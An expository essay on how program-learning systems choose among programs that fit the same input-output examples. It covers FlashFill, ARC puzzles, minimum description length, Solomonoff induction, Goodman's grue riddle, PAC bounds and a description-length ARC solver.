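# How program-learning systems choose among programs that fit the same examples

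## Why examples do not settle which program is learned

In programming by example, a person supplies a few inputs, each paired with the output it should produce, and a system searches for a program that turns every one of those inputs into its output. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (Khan, Gulwani and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in the usual way, as a set of input-output pairs, and counts as a solution any program that returns the right output for every pair. This definition places no condition on what the program does with other inputs. But those are the inputs the person cares about, since they already know the outputs for the ones they supplied.

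Suppose the list [2, 7] should give 7 and the list [1, 4, 9] should give 9. The programs "take the last element" and "take the largest element" both fit these examples, but on [5, 3] the first returns 3 and the second returns 5. Both example lists are in ascending order, and the last element of an ascending list is always the largest, so no number of additional ascending lists can distinguish the two programs.

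The two pairs are the *specification*, which is all the information the learner has about the wanted program. The system's *search space* is the set of programs it can write, which designers often fix by giving it a small purpose-built programming language. A *consistent program* is one that reproduces every given example. The *intended rule* is whatever the person had in mind, and the search space may not contain it. The input [5, 3] is *off-distribution* because it is unsorted and the examples contain no unsorted list.

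"Last" and "largest" are only the two most natural candidates:

| Program | [2, 7] | [1, 4, 9] | [3, 8] | [5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last element | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Take the largest element | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Take the largest odd number | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Return 7 for [2, 7], 9 for [1, 4, 9], and 40 for anything else | 7 | 9 | 40 | 40 |

Programs that fit the examples can give different answers even on an ordinary sorted list like [3, 8], where "largest odd number" returns 3 but "last" and "largest" return 8. The program in the bottom row is a lookup table with a fallback value. It fits both examples, and would still fit them if any other number replaced the 40. So in a language that can express such tables, the two examples rule out no answer on [5, 3]. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) makes the general point that, with no limit on the complexity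 of programs, a learner can find one that explains any specification, whether or not it is the program that produced the examples. Most people would reject the lookup table as needlessly complicated, which seems reasonable, but the preference for short programs comes from outside the examples.

### FlashFill

The best-known system of this kind is FlashFill. A user types the desired result into one or two cells of a spreadsheet column, and the system fills in the rest. Microsoft released it as a feature of Excel 2013, according to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). Gulwani (2011) described the underlying method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. He studied Excel help forums and found that people who wanted a string-processing program mostly described it with examples. The expert who answered them often needed several rounds of exchange over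 days, because the examples did not determine which program the user wanted.

His system writes programs in a small language for strings. A program can copy a piece of the input, print a fixed string, join such parts together, loop, and branch on a condition. It locates the ends of a copied piece by pattern, for instance "just before the first number". For each example, the algorithm builds the set of all branch-free programs that produce the desired output (with some restrictions on loops). These sets are too large to list, so the algorithm stores each one as a graph whose paths stand for programs. It then intersects the sets from different examples. When no single branch-free program fits all the examples, the algorithm sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart. The result is a set, often huge, of programs consistent with the examples, and the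 system must still choose one to fill the column.

A single phone number is enough to see how these programs diverge. Gulwani lists five of the many rules that extract 706 from the string 425-706-7709:

- the second number
- the second-to-last run of letters or digits
- whatever stands between the first hyphen and the last
- the first number with a hyphen on both sides
- the first number that follows a number and a hyphen

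All five rules fit the example, but they give three different outputs when a country code is added to make the string 1-425-706-7709. Counting back from the end still gives 706, cutting between the first and last hyphens gives 425-706, and the other three rules give 425.

### ARC

Researchers also test program learners on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. One unstated rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the solver has to apply that rule to a further grid whose output is hidden. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give the dimensions: typically two to five example pairs, grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, and up to ten colours. Most puzzles have one hidden output and some have several. *MADIL* (2025), which describes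 a program-learning system for these puzzles, puts the average at 3.3 example pairs and adds that an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. (This is the format of the first two editions. The third is interactive, as the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains.)

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, acknowledges that examples can leave the rule open. It allows two guesses, partly because certain tasks have "explicit ambiguity" that takes a second guess to resolve. Even so, people do well at these puzzles. Every task that Chollet and colleagues kept for the evaluation sets of the second edition had been solved by at least two members of the public, partly because the designers dropped the tasks on which people failed. Still, this means that different people can arrive at the same answer from three pairs of grids that do not force it. The designers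 attribute this to basic knowledge that people share about objects, counting and geometry. A program learner lacks this knowledge unless somebody builds it in or the system acquires it from other data.

### What counts as underspecification

Whether a specification E is *underspecified* depends on the search space L and the set X of inputs on which the program will have to work. E is underspecified when L contains two programs f and g that both reproduce every example in E, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some input x in X.

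The definition includes L because the language determines whether more than one program can fit the examples. If a system's language can express "last" but not "largest" or any of the other rivals, only one consistent program remains, and the two list examples look like a complete specification. The designer of the language has then already made the choice, possibly wrongly. The role of X is subtler and is easiest to see in two cases where having several consistent programs does no harm.

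Two programs that fit the same examples may be different code for the same function. "Reverse the list and take the first element" and "take the last element" give the same output on every input, so it makes no difference to the user which one a system returns. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have to handle such duplicates explicitly because they use a language model to propose programs. A language model assigns probabilities to source code, so two texts for one function get separate probabilities. No algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether two of them agree on every input, so Chan and Cotterell run the candidates on a finite sample of inputs and merge those that agree on the whole sample. If the sample lacks inputs that distinguish two different programs, those programs are merged too. For example, "last" and "largest"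 would be merged if the sample contained only sorted lists.

The other harmless case is when programs differ only on inputs that never occur. Gulwani reconstructs a forum thread in which a user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from messy rows of text. The expert's first two programs failed on rows the user had not shown. His third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and she was satisfied. He could also have required digits instead of arbitrary characters, or a number beginning with 865. These are three different functions, but they may never return different results on her spreadsheet. Gulwani concludes that a spreadsheet tool only needs to narrow the candidates to a set of programs that agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, rather than find the one right program.

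That standard is sensible for a spreadsheet, because all the rows are present and somebody can look at them, but it is fragile. A colleague of Gulwani's wanted to count visits to the pages in his "pictures" directory, and gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for those pages and 0 for everything else. The tool had no built-in way to test for the word "pictures", but it found a program that tested whether the address contained at least six slashes. The counts were right because the pages in his data that passed this test were exactly the picture pages. If he had later added a page directly inside the pictures directory, with one slash fewer, the program would have output 0 for it.

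Chan and Cotterell assume a probability distribution μ over the inputs a program will receive. They define the error of a program f as the probability that f(x) differs from f\*(x), where x is drawn at random from μ and f\* is the target program. If μ produces only sorted lists, "last" has an error of zero even when the person meant "largest". If one list in ten is unsorted, the error can be anything up to a tenth. Calling a disagreement harmless therefore means predicting which inputs the program will receive. In a finished spreadsheet the inputs are already there to check, but elsewhere someone has to make that prediction without seeing them.

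### Two other ways to get a wrong program

A noisy example is one that contains a mistake. In one of Gulwani's cases, the user turned "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." and "Mary Leslie" into "Mary, L.", but typed "Kimberley, J." for "Kimberly Jones". The system finds no program that fits all three, so it sets the odd one aside, learns from the other two, and asks whether she meant "Kimberly, J." This remedy is the opposite of what underspecification calls for, because dropping an example never rules out a consistent program and may let in more. Some ARC puzzles also had a few wrong cells in their example pairs, which human testers ignored. A learner that had to reproduce every cell would have rejected the intended rule.

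In the remaining case, the system fails to find a program that fits the examples. Khan and colleagues asked a language model for a program that extracts the street and postcode from an address, and the program it wrote left the name of the town in. This contradicts the examples in the request, so running the program on them exposes the mistake. The same check would not catch a program that fits the examples but has the wrong rule. *RobustFill* (2017), which trains a neural network to write FlashFill-style programs, shows a sample of the network's errors that includes both kinds. Some programs did not reproduce the given examples, and others did but went wrong on further rows.

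### The term in machine learning

Gulwani wrote in 2011 that examples may lead to "under-specification". For machine learning at large, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early phase, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Early data are not enough to distinguish such pairs, and in their simulation two fits of this kind predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier,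 ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread, rather than the lower average, is the evidence of underspecification, because it means that changing only the seed changed how well a model classified pixelated pictures. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work on "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity", which had also found many near-equal models for one problem, and they present their own contribution as evidence of how common this is in practice. Program learning differs mainly in that the candidates tie exactly, since every consistent program reproduces all the examples, whereas trained models only need to score about equally well.

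### What the choice depends on

*ValiAssist* (2026), in a short review of program-learning tools, notes that each needs a way to choose among the programs that fit the examples. FlashFill ranks these programs, while other tools, such as the data-cleaning tool Wrangler, show previews and let the user resolve the ambiguity. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) describes a program-learning system as a language plus a ranking function, which together return the top-ranked program among those that satisfy every example. On that description, two systems could receive the same two lists, one could return "last" and the other "largest", and both would meet the specification.

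When several programs fit the same examples, something other than the examples determines which one the system learns. It could be a preference for short programs, or the programming language, which makes some programs shorter than others. It could also be a model that has learned which programs people tend to want, or just the order in which the search tried them.

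## Choosing the program with the shortest description

Preferring short programs is one of the oldest and most studied ways to choose among programs that fit the same examples. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this preference exact. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea with sequences of 10,000 bits. If a sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line program can print it. If the bits come from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints them almost certainly must contain the whole sequence. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible, so MDL equates learning with finding the shortest description.

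### The two-part code

The simplest version of MDL describes the data in two parts: a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits to write down, and the data D encoded with the help of H, which takes another L(D|H) bits. MDL picks the H for which L(H) + L(D|H) is smallest. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its many coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors, which the second part has to record. The total is usually smallest for a curve in between.

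In program learning, H is a program and D is the list of example outputs, with the inputs treated as known. A consistent program already produces every output, so the second part of the description is empty and L(D|H) = 0. If the encoding cannot record exceptions, an inconsistent program cannot describe the data, so MDL returns the shortest consistent program.

Consider again the examples [2, 7] → 7 and [1, 4, 9] → 9, and a small language with eight symbols: last, fold, if, >, 0, x, a and b. The symbol x stands for the input list. A fold goes through a list one element at a time and keeps a running result, where a is the result so far and b is the next element. If all eight symbols are equally likely, each costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The two rules then look like this:

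- "Take the last element" is last(x), which has two symbols and costs 6 bits.
- "Take the largest element" is fold(x, 0, if(a > b, a, b)), which has nine symbols and costs 27 bits.

Brackets and commas don't count toward a program's length, because each symbol takes a fixed number of arguments and a reader can tell where the program ends without them. The fold starts at 0, which is correct as long as the list has no negative numbers. No one-symbol program fits the examples, so last(x) is the shortest consistent program. An MDL learner returns last(x), which outputs 3 on [5, 3].

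A code that allows exceptions can lead to a different choice. Suppose one extra bit per example marks whether the program gets the output right, and 8 more bits give the correct output when it does not. Every program needs the same number of marker bits, so the comparison can ignore them. If the user now adds [5, 3] → 5, "last" with one exception takes 6 + 8 = 14 bits, while "largest" still takes 27. The learner therefore keeps "last" and treats the 5 as a typing mistake. It switches to "largest" only after three such examples, when "last" would take 30 bits.

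The same code can also describe a lookup table, as the program 0 with every output recorded as an exception. For the original two examples, this table takes 3 + 16 = 19 bits, which is longer than "last" but shorter than "largest". With only two examples, a sensible rule can be longer than the outputs it is meant to compress. The program "largest" becomes shorter than the table only at the fourth example. The rest of this section uses the strict version, without exceptions.

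### Why the shortest program is also the most probable one

Description lengths are probabilities in another notation. An outcome with probability P can have a codeword of about −log₂ P bits, so that likely outcomes get short codewords. Take a *program prior*, which gives each program a probability before the examples are seen, and set L(H) = −log₂ P(H) and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). Then

L(H) + L(D|H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)].

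Suppose a program H has prior probability P(H) = 2^(−L(H)), where L(H) is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the prior probability. By Bayes's rule, the probability of H given the examples D is P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D), and P(D) is the same for every program. The most probable program given the examples is therefore the one with the smallest total length, which is L(H) plus the −log₂ P(D|H) bits needed to encode the examples using H.

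DreamCoder, a program-learning system that builds its own library of functions, has a prior that favors shorter programs. This prior multiplies the probabilities of all the functions in a program, so each extra function makes the program less probable (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021, *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*).

In the eight-symbol language, "last" has a prior probability of 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 64, and "largest" has 2⁻²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million. The prior odds are therefore 2²¹ to 1, or about two million to one, in favour of "last". Both programs reproduce the examples with certainty, so P(D|H) is 1 for both and the examples don't change these odds. I doubt that anyone who saw only [2, 7] → 7 and [1, 4, 9] → 9 would be that confident that the person meant "last".

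### Solomonoff and Rissanen

According to Grünwald, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 paper on inductive inference introduced the idea that the best model of some data is the shortest program that prints it. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968. Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978 without knowing of Solomonoff's work. He was inspired partly by Andrei Kolmogorov's 1965 work on the length of the shortest program for a sequence, now called its Kolmogorov complexity.

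Solomonoff did not simply pick the shortest program. His prior, in the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, assigns to a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The programs run on a universal machine, which is one that can carry out any computation. To predict the next bit, one divides the M of the longer string by the M of the string so far. All programs that fit the data contribute, and short ones contribute most. The difference from MDL is often small. In the eight-symbol language, fold(x, 0, b) is another way to write "last", because it replaces the running result with the next element until the list ends. It costs 12 bits, so counting it raises the total probability of "last" by only one part in 64.

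*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* presents this prior as an essentially unique, universal solution to sequence prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the theorem behind this claim in a few lines. A predictor's loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each outcome that occurred. On any sequence, the loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most −log₂ w. A mixture that includes "largest" with weight 2⁻²⁷ therefore has a loss at most 27 bits greater than that of someone who knew from the start that the rule was "largest".

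That is a strong guarantee over a long run, but it doesn't rule out a confident mistake on [5, 3]. Suppose "last" and "largest" are the only candidate programs. The mixture gives the answer 5 a probability of about 2⁻²¹, so if 5 is right, it loses about 21 bits on that one prediction. That loss is still within the guaranteed bound. The guarantee limits how often a learner can make such mistakes, but the person with a spreadsheet may care about avoiding the first one.

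Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every sequence. Grünwald describes the practical remedy of replacing the general-purpose language with a more restricted one in which the shortest description can be computed. The small languages of program-learning systems fit this pattern. However, some regular data have no short description in the restricted language, so somebody has to decide which regularities to give up.

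### The invariance theorem and its constant

The length of a program depends on the language, but the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much. Let K_A(f) and K_B(f) be the lengths of the shortest programs for f in any two general-purpose programming languages A and B. These lengths differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every f. This is because anyone can turn a program in B into a program in A by putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it, and vice versa. So c is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

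A and B can still rank programs differently. Suppose f is shorter than g in language A. Moving to B can lengthen f by c and shorten g by c, so f is certain to remain shorter only if the original gap exceeds 2c. An interpreter for a real programming language is usually far longer than a program that picks one element from a list, so the theorem allows either order for rules as small as "last" and "largest".

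The eight-symbol language shows how little it takes to reverse the order. The table gives the cheapest way to write each rule after small changes to the vocabulary. (These toy languages are not general-purpose, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.)

| Symbols in the language | Cost of "last" | Cost of "largest" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 6 bits | 27 bits | 2,097,152 to 1 for "last" |
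| largest replaces last | 12 bits | 6 bits | 64 to 1 for "largest" |
| Neither (seven symbols) | 11.2 bits | 25.3 bits | 16,807 to 1 for "last" |
| Both (nine symbols) | 6.3 bits | 6.3 bits | even |

Swapping a single symbol changes the answer on [5, 3] from 3 to 5. The third row gives some support for preferring simplicity, since "last" is much shorter there even though neither rule has its own symbol. But this result also depends on choosing fold as the basic way to process a list. In a language with a built-in sorting function and no fold, the result could be different.

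Grünwald concedes that for small samples the choice "may depend on arbitrary details of the syntax". Sterkenburg makes the stronger claim that if two machines are chosen after the sequence, the difference between the sequence's complexities on those machines can be "literally anything". The invariance theorem does guarantee that for two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

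More ascending lists do not make the constant irrelevant. L(D|H) stays at 0 for both "last" and "largest", so the 21-bit difference between them still determines the choice after a million examples, as it did after two. More data of this kind therefore cannot overwhelm a bad prior.

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction also respond to its dependence on the choice of machine by arguing that predictions from different machines converge in the limit. They can answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by proposing computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot give both answers, because different computable approximations do not always converge with each other.

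### Grue

Philosophers met this problem in the 1950s, in Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines something as *grue* if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

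Goodman argued that "grue" is not more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time, since that depends on which words are basic. He defined a partner term, *bleen*, which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The two vocabularies mirror each other, so the form of their definitions is no basis for choosing between them.

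The list example has the same structure. Ascending lists correspond to emeralds examined before t, and unsorted lists correspond to all the others. Whichever rule has its own symbol looks simple. The list example is harder in one respect. Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but "largest" is as ordinary a rule as "last", so intuition doesn't help us tell which rule is contrived.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. He preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many past generalisations and "grue" in hardly any. A program learner could do something similar by giving short names to functions that were useful in earlier tasks, as DreamCoder does with its learned library. The choice of language then depends on past tasks, which helps only if new tasks resemble them.

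Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is less troubled by the riddle. He compares "grue" to a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would change languages, or define multiplication once in terms of F and never use F again. He grants that it is a real puzzle why some concepts go "against the grain of the world", but thinks the puzzle is about the world and can't be solved by analyzing language. He also calls grue a "small-n effect", because in a language that allows definitions, a bad vocabulary adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the hypotheses grow. I find this convincing for large scientific theories. But in programming by example n is small, and the whole program may be shorter than the definition that would repair the vocabulary.

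*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) gives an extreme case of the problem. Any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 if the symbol Ξ is defined suitably, and then every theory is equally short. Scorzato's remedy is to count a theory's connection to measurement toward its length. A theory has to list the quantities that people can measure directly, and in general nobody can measure Ξ directly and report it as a central value with an ordinary error bar. This would count against absurd symbols such as Ξ, but it is hard to see how it could choose between "last" and "largest", since anyone can read both off a list. Scorzato acknowledges that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted.

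### What a short program guarantees

There is a theorem that seems to justify short programs without any appeal to intuition. It belongs to the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Chan and Cotterell state a version for programs. Draw N inputs independently from μ, the distribution of inputs over which they measure a program's error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that is right on all N inputs satisfies

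error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where p(f) is its prior probability. The quantity ln(1/p(f)) is just the description length in different units (bits times 0.693), so a shorter program gets a better guarantee.

The proof starts with a program f whose error is above ε. Such a program gets a random input right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets N independent inputs all right with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The right-hand side of the bound gives each program its own threshold ε, for which e^(−εN) equals p(f) × δ. These values add up to at most δ over all programs, because the prior probabilities sum to at most 1. The chance that any program with error above its threshold gets all N inputs right is therefore at most δ.

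In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and an error of at most 5%, the 6-bit program needs (4.16 + 3.00) / 0.05, or 144 random examples. The 27-bit program needs (18.71 + 3.00) / 0.05, or 435. The extra 21 bits only triple the number of examples, though they make the program two million times less probable. Blumer and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations gives a fast learning algorithm in Valiant's sense.

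People who supply examples by hand rarely give close to 144. With two examples, the bound on the error for "last" is 3.6, which is uninformative because an error probability can't exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at eight examples for "last" and at 22 for "largest". With three examples and δ = 0.05, it is below 1 only for a program with a prior probability above 99.5%.

The larger difficulty is that the bound depends on the distribution μ. If μ produces only ascending lists, the bound holds for both "last" and "largest" but implies nothing about [5, 3]. If μ produces unsorted lists 4% of the time, "last" can be wrong on all of them and still have an error below 5%. Aaronson regards the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples as the most serious drawback of the basic theory. He compares learning under this assumption to preparing for an exam by solving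 last year's problems.

The assumption that examples are drawn at random also matters. If one list in ten were unsorted, 144 random examples would almost certainly include some unsorted lists, and any on which the rules disagree would rule out the wrong one. Two random examples would both be sorted 81% of the time. A person typing in examples does not draw them at random and may pick sorted lists every time. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) also stress that these results apply to a constrained setting with noiseless, independent samples from one distribution.

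The theorem's connection to simplicity is also doubtful. The proof requires only that the prior be fixed before anyone sees the examples and that its probabilities sum to at most 1. If a prior gave the nine-symbol program for "largest" a probability of 1/64, that program would also qualify with 144 examples, however long its code. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) rejects the common idea that such bounds explain or prove Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg has a similar doubt about Solomonoff's theory. Its predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every candidate in a very large class, and he does not see what simplicity adds to this.

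### Is the shortest consistent program the intended one?

The argument that it is needs two premises:

1. The intended rule has a short program in this language.
2. Every consistent program that disagrees with the intended rule on some input is longer.

The conclusion follows from the premise about rivals, provided that the language can express the intended rule. If the intended rule is short, a counting argument makes that premise more plausible.

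In a code like the one above, at most 2^L programs have a length of L bits or less. If the intended rule takes 6 bits, at most 63 other programs are as short. Suppose that outputs are numbers from 0 to 255, and that a wrong program gives the right output by luck one time in 256. It then passes two examples one time in 65,536, and the chance that any of the 63 other programs passes both is about one in a thousand. If the intended rule takes 27 bits, there may be as many as 134 million other programs, of which about 2,000 could pass both by luck. A short program that fits the examples is therefore unlikely to fit by luck, while lucky fits are common among long programs. This is the best argument I know for preferring short programs.

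But "last" agrees with "largest" on every ascending list, because the last item of such a list is its largest, so the calculation about fitting the examples by luck does not apply. If the person meant "largest", the intended rule has a rival that also fits the examples and is 21 bits shorter. The premise about rivals is then false, and the learner returns the wrong program. A preference for short programs protects well against lookup tables and strange formulas, but not against a simple rule that matches the intended one on the kind of input the examples contain. It can even steer the learner towards that rule.

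The assumption that the intended rule is short can also be wrong. In Gulwani's case of the "pictures" directory, the tool's language had no test for that word, so the intended rule could not be written in it at any length. Wong and colleagues describe a subtler failure in a drawing language. Given programs that draw polygons with sides of length 3, a system that looks for the most compact set of functions may extract "draw a polygon with n sides of length 3". A programmer would probably prefer a function that also lets the length vary, but that function takes extra bits to describe, and the length never varies in the examples.

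Defenders of simplicity point out that no learner can entirely avoid preferring short programs. A prior over infinitely many programs must sum to at most 1, so only finitely many programs can have a probability above any given positive value, and every program beyond some length falls below it. Every prior therefore favours short programs in the long run, even those of people who reject Occam's razor. But this limits only the probabilities of sufficiently long programs, so a prior can still rank any two particular programs, such as "last" and "largest", in either order.

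The strongest defence seems to me to be Grünwald's reply to critics who ask why a complex world should have simple models. He argues that MDL is a strategy, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Even if the true curve is exponential, a learner restricted to polynomials should start with a low degree and raise it as data arrive. With few points, a complicated curve may fit perfectly but predict terribly, while a simple one will do about as well on new points as on the old ones. This defence is persuasive for future data "coming from the same source", but it doesn't cover a user who wants the largest element of a list and gives only ascending lists as examples, because the program must also work on lists from a different source.

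He also denies that the choice of code is arbitrary. More refined versions of MDL prescribe a particular code, chosen to perform well in the worst case, and the resulting complexity does not depend on how one writes the model down. This largely answers the objection for families of statistical models with adjustable parameters. Programs in a hand-built language do not form such a family, so the language's designers usually have to use the two-part code and judge for themselves which functions should be short.

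The language designer's judgment can be very good. A designer who knows that users often want the largest element can add a symbol for it, which makes that rule as short as the competing one. Sterkenburg observes that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so the advice to prefer simple hypotheses means little until someone specifies the measure. When the shortest program is the intended one, this is due in large part to the choice of language.

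## Description length at work in systems for ARC puzzles

Two research projects have built ARC solvers around description length. Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, designed a small language for describing grids. His system searches for the model in that language that describes a puzzle's example pairs in the fewest bits. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University train a small neural network on one puzzle at a time. Training reduces a quantity that stands in for the length of a program that prints the puzzle. Both systems depend on a designed vocabulary, as the eight-symbol list language did, so some of their success may come from the designers' choice of what can be described briefly rather than from the preference for short descriptions.

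### Models that both read and draw grids

Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, describes what the grids contain, whereas most program learners for ARC look for a chain of operations that turns the input grid into the output grid. A *grid model* is a template with a size, a background colour and a stack of objects. Each object is a point or a rectangle, and a rectangle has a position, size, colour and mask that marks which of its cells are filled. Any part of the template can be a fixed value or an unknown. In the model for output grids, a part can also be an expression that refers to the input grid, such as "the colour of the top object". The only arithmetic in the 2021 language is zero, addition and subtraction.

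The system can use the same template to parse a grid or to generate one. It parses a grid by finding values for the unknowns that reproduce the grid as closely as possible, and it generates one by evaluating the expressions and drawing the result. A complete model for a puzzle consists of an input model and an output model. The system predicts a missing output by parsing the test input, then using the values it found to generate the answer from the output model.

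Ferré's method counts bits with the two-part code, except that the data include the input grids as well as the outputs. For each grid, the second part records the value of every unknown and lists every cell that the model gets wrong. Take an input grid of 12 rows and 13 columns with a red 4 × 4 square on a black background and a yellow 2 × 2 square on top of it. Encoding a position in this grid takes 7.3 bits, and encoding a colour takes 3.3. A wrong cell takes about 12 bits in all, so listing the 16 coloured cells takes about 186. A model with one rectangle can describe the red square in 23 bits and list the four yellow cells as exceptions, for a total of about 69. With two rectangles, the total falls to about 43.

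These description lengths build in some preferences. A black background takes 0.14 bits and any other background takes 6.6, because most ARC puzzles have a black one. Introducing an expression takes fewer bits than introducing an unknown, which steers the search towards outputs that depend on inputs. References between similar parts also take fewer bits, so the height of an output object is more likely to come from another object's height than from that object's width. If every object in the examples is square, height and width fit the examples equally well, and the preference for height comes only from the description lengths.

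### One puzzle from start to finish

The grid just described is the first input of training puzzle b94a9452. Its output is the large square cut out of its background with the two colours exchanged, which gives a yellow 4 × 4 grid with a red 2 × 2 square in the middle. The search starts from a model that leaves everything about both grids unknown. It then tries small changes, such as adding an object or replacing an unknown with a value or expression, and keeps one that shortens the total description length. Ferré divides the lengths for inputs and outputs by their respective starting values, so each begins at 1 and their sum begins at 2.

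| Steps | What the model gains | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input contains a rectangle | 1.272 |
| 2 | The output has the size of that rectangle | 1.031 |
| 3–4 | The output contains a rectangle with the colour of the input rectangle | 0.732 |
| 5 | The input contains another rectangle, on top | 0.688 |
| 6 | The output background has the top rectangle's colour | 0.549 |
| 7–8 | The output rectangle has the top rectangle's size and mask | 0.381 |
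| 9–11 | Its position is the top rectangle's position minus the bottom one's | 0.259 |
| 12–14 | The input rectangles are solid and the background is black | 0.241 |
| 15–20 | Every input grid has 12 rows (and positions and sizes split into coordinates) | 0.199 |

The model grows from 18 to 127 bits, while the encoded data shrink from 12,359 to 1,711 bits. The output grids then require no bits, because the model computes them entirely from the inputs.

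The test input has a light blue 2 × 2 square at row 3, column 4, on top of a green 6 × 6 square at row 1, column 2. The output model therefore correctly draws a 6 × 6 light blue grid and places a green 2 × 2 square at row 3 − 1 = 2, column 4 − 2 = 2.

The system has already solved the puzzle at step 11, but it keeps searching because it can still save bits. The number of rows has no bearing on the rule, but stating it once in the model takes fewer bits than recording it for every grid. The test grid has 14 rows, which contradicts the model. The system reaches the answer only because its parser allows up to three departures from the model on a test grid.

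Another candidate for steps 9–11 was the rule "draw the small square in the middle". Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, quotes a person who described the small square as "centered inside the large square". If that holds in every example, this rule fits them too, but it gives a different output whenever a small square is off-centre. The 2021 language cannot express the rule, because finding the middle requires division. The 2023 language has division, but subtracting one size from the other and halving the result takes one more operation than subtracting two positions, so the rule would lose on length.

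### From 5 puzzles to 128

Ferré developed the system over about five years, and its scores rose throughout. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Developers may study the public training puzzles but should not look at the evaluation puzzles, and the contest puzzles are secret.

| Version | Training (400 puzzles) | Evaluation (400) | Contest (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1.25% | 0% | |
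| October 2021 | 7.25% | 1.5% | |
| 2023 | 24% | 5.75% | 2% |
| *MADIL*, 2025 | 32.1% | 15.1% | 7% |

The rise from 5 to 29 solved training puzzles in the first year is some evidence for preferring short descriptions. The final version of that year used 30 seconds per puzzle. According to Ferré, the kinds of object and arithmetic in the models hardly changed, and the gains came mostly from more flexible parsing and a better search, both guided by description length. The system even solved a puzzle that required filling a 3 × 3 grid with its most common colour, although its language had no way to count. The shortest description made the most common colour the background, because that left the fewest cells to describe separately.

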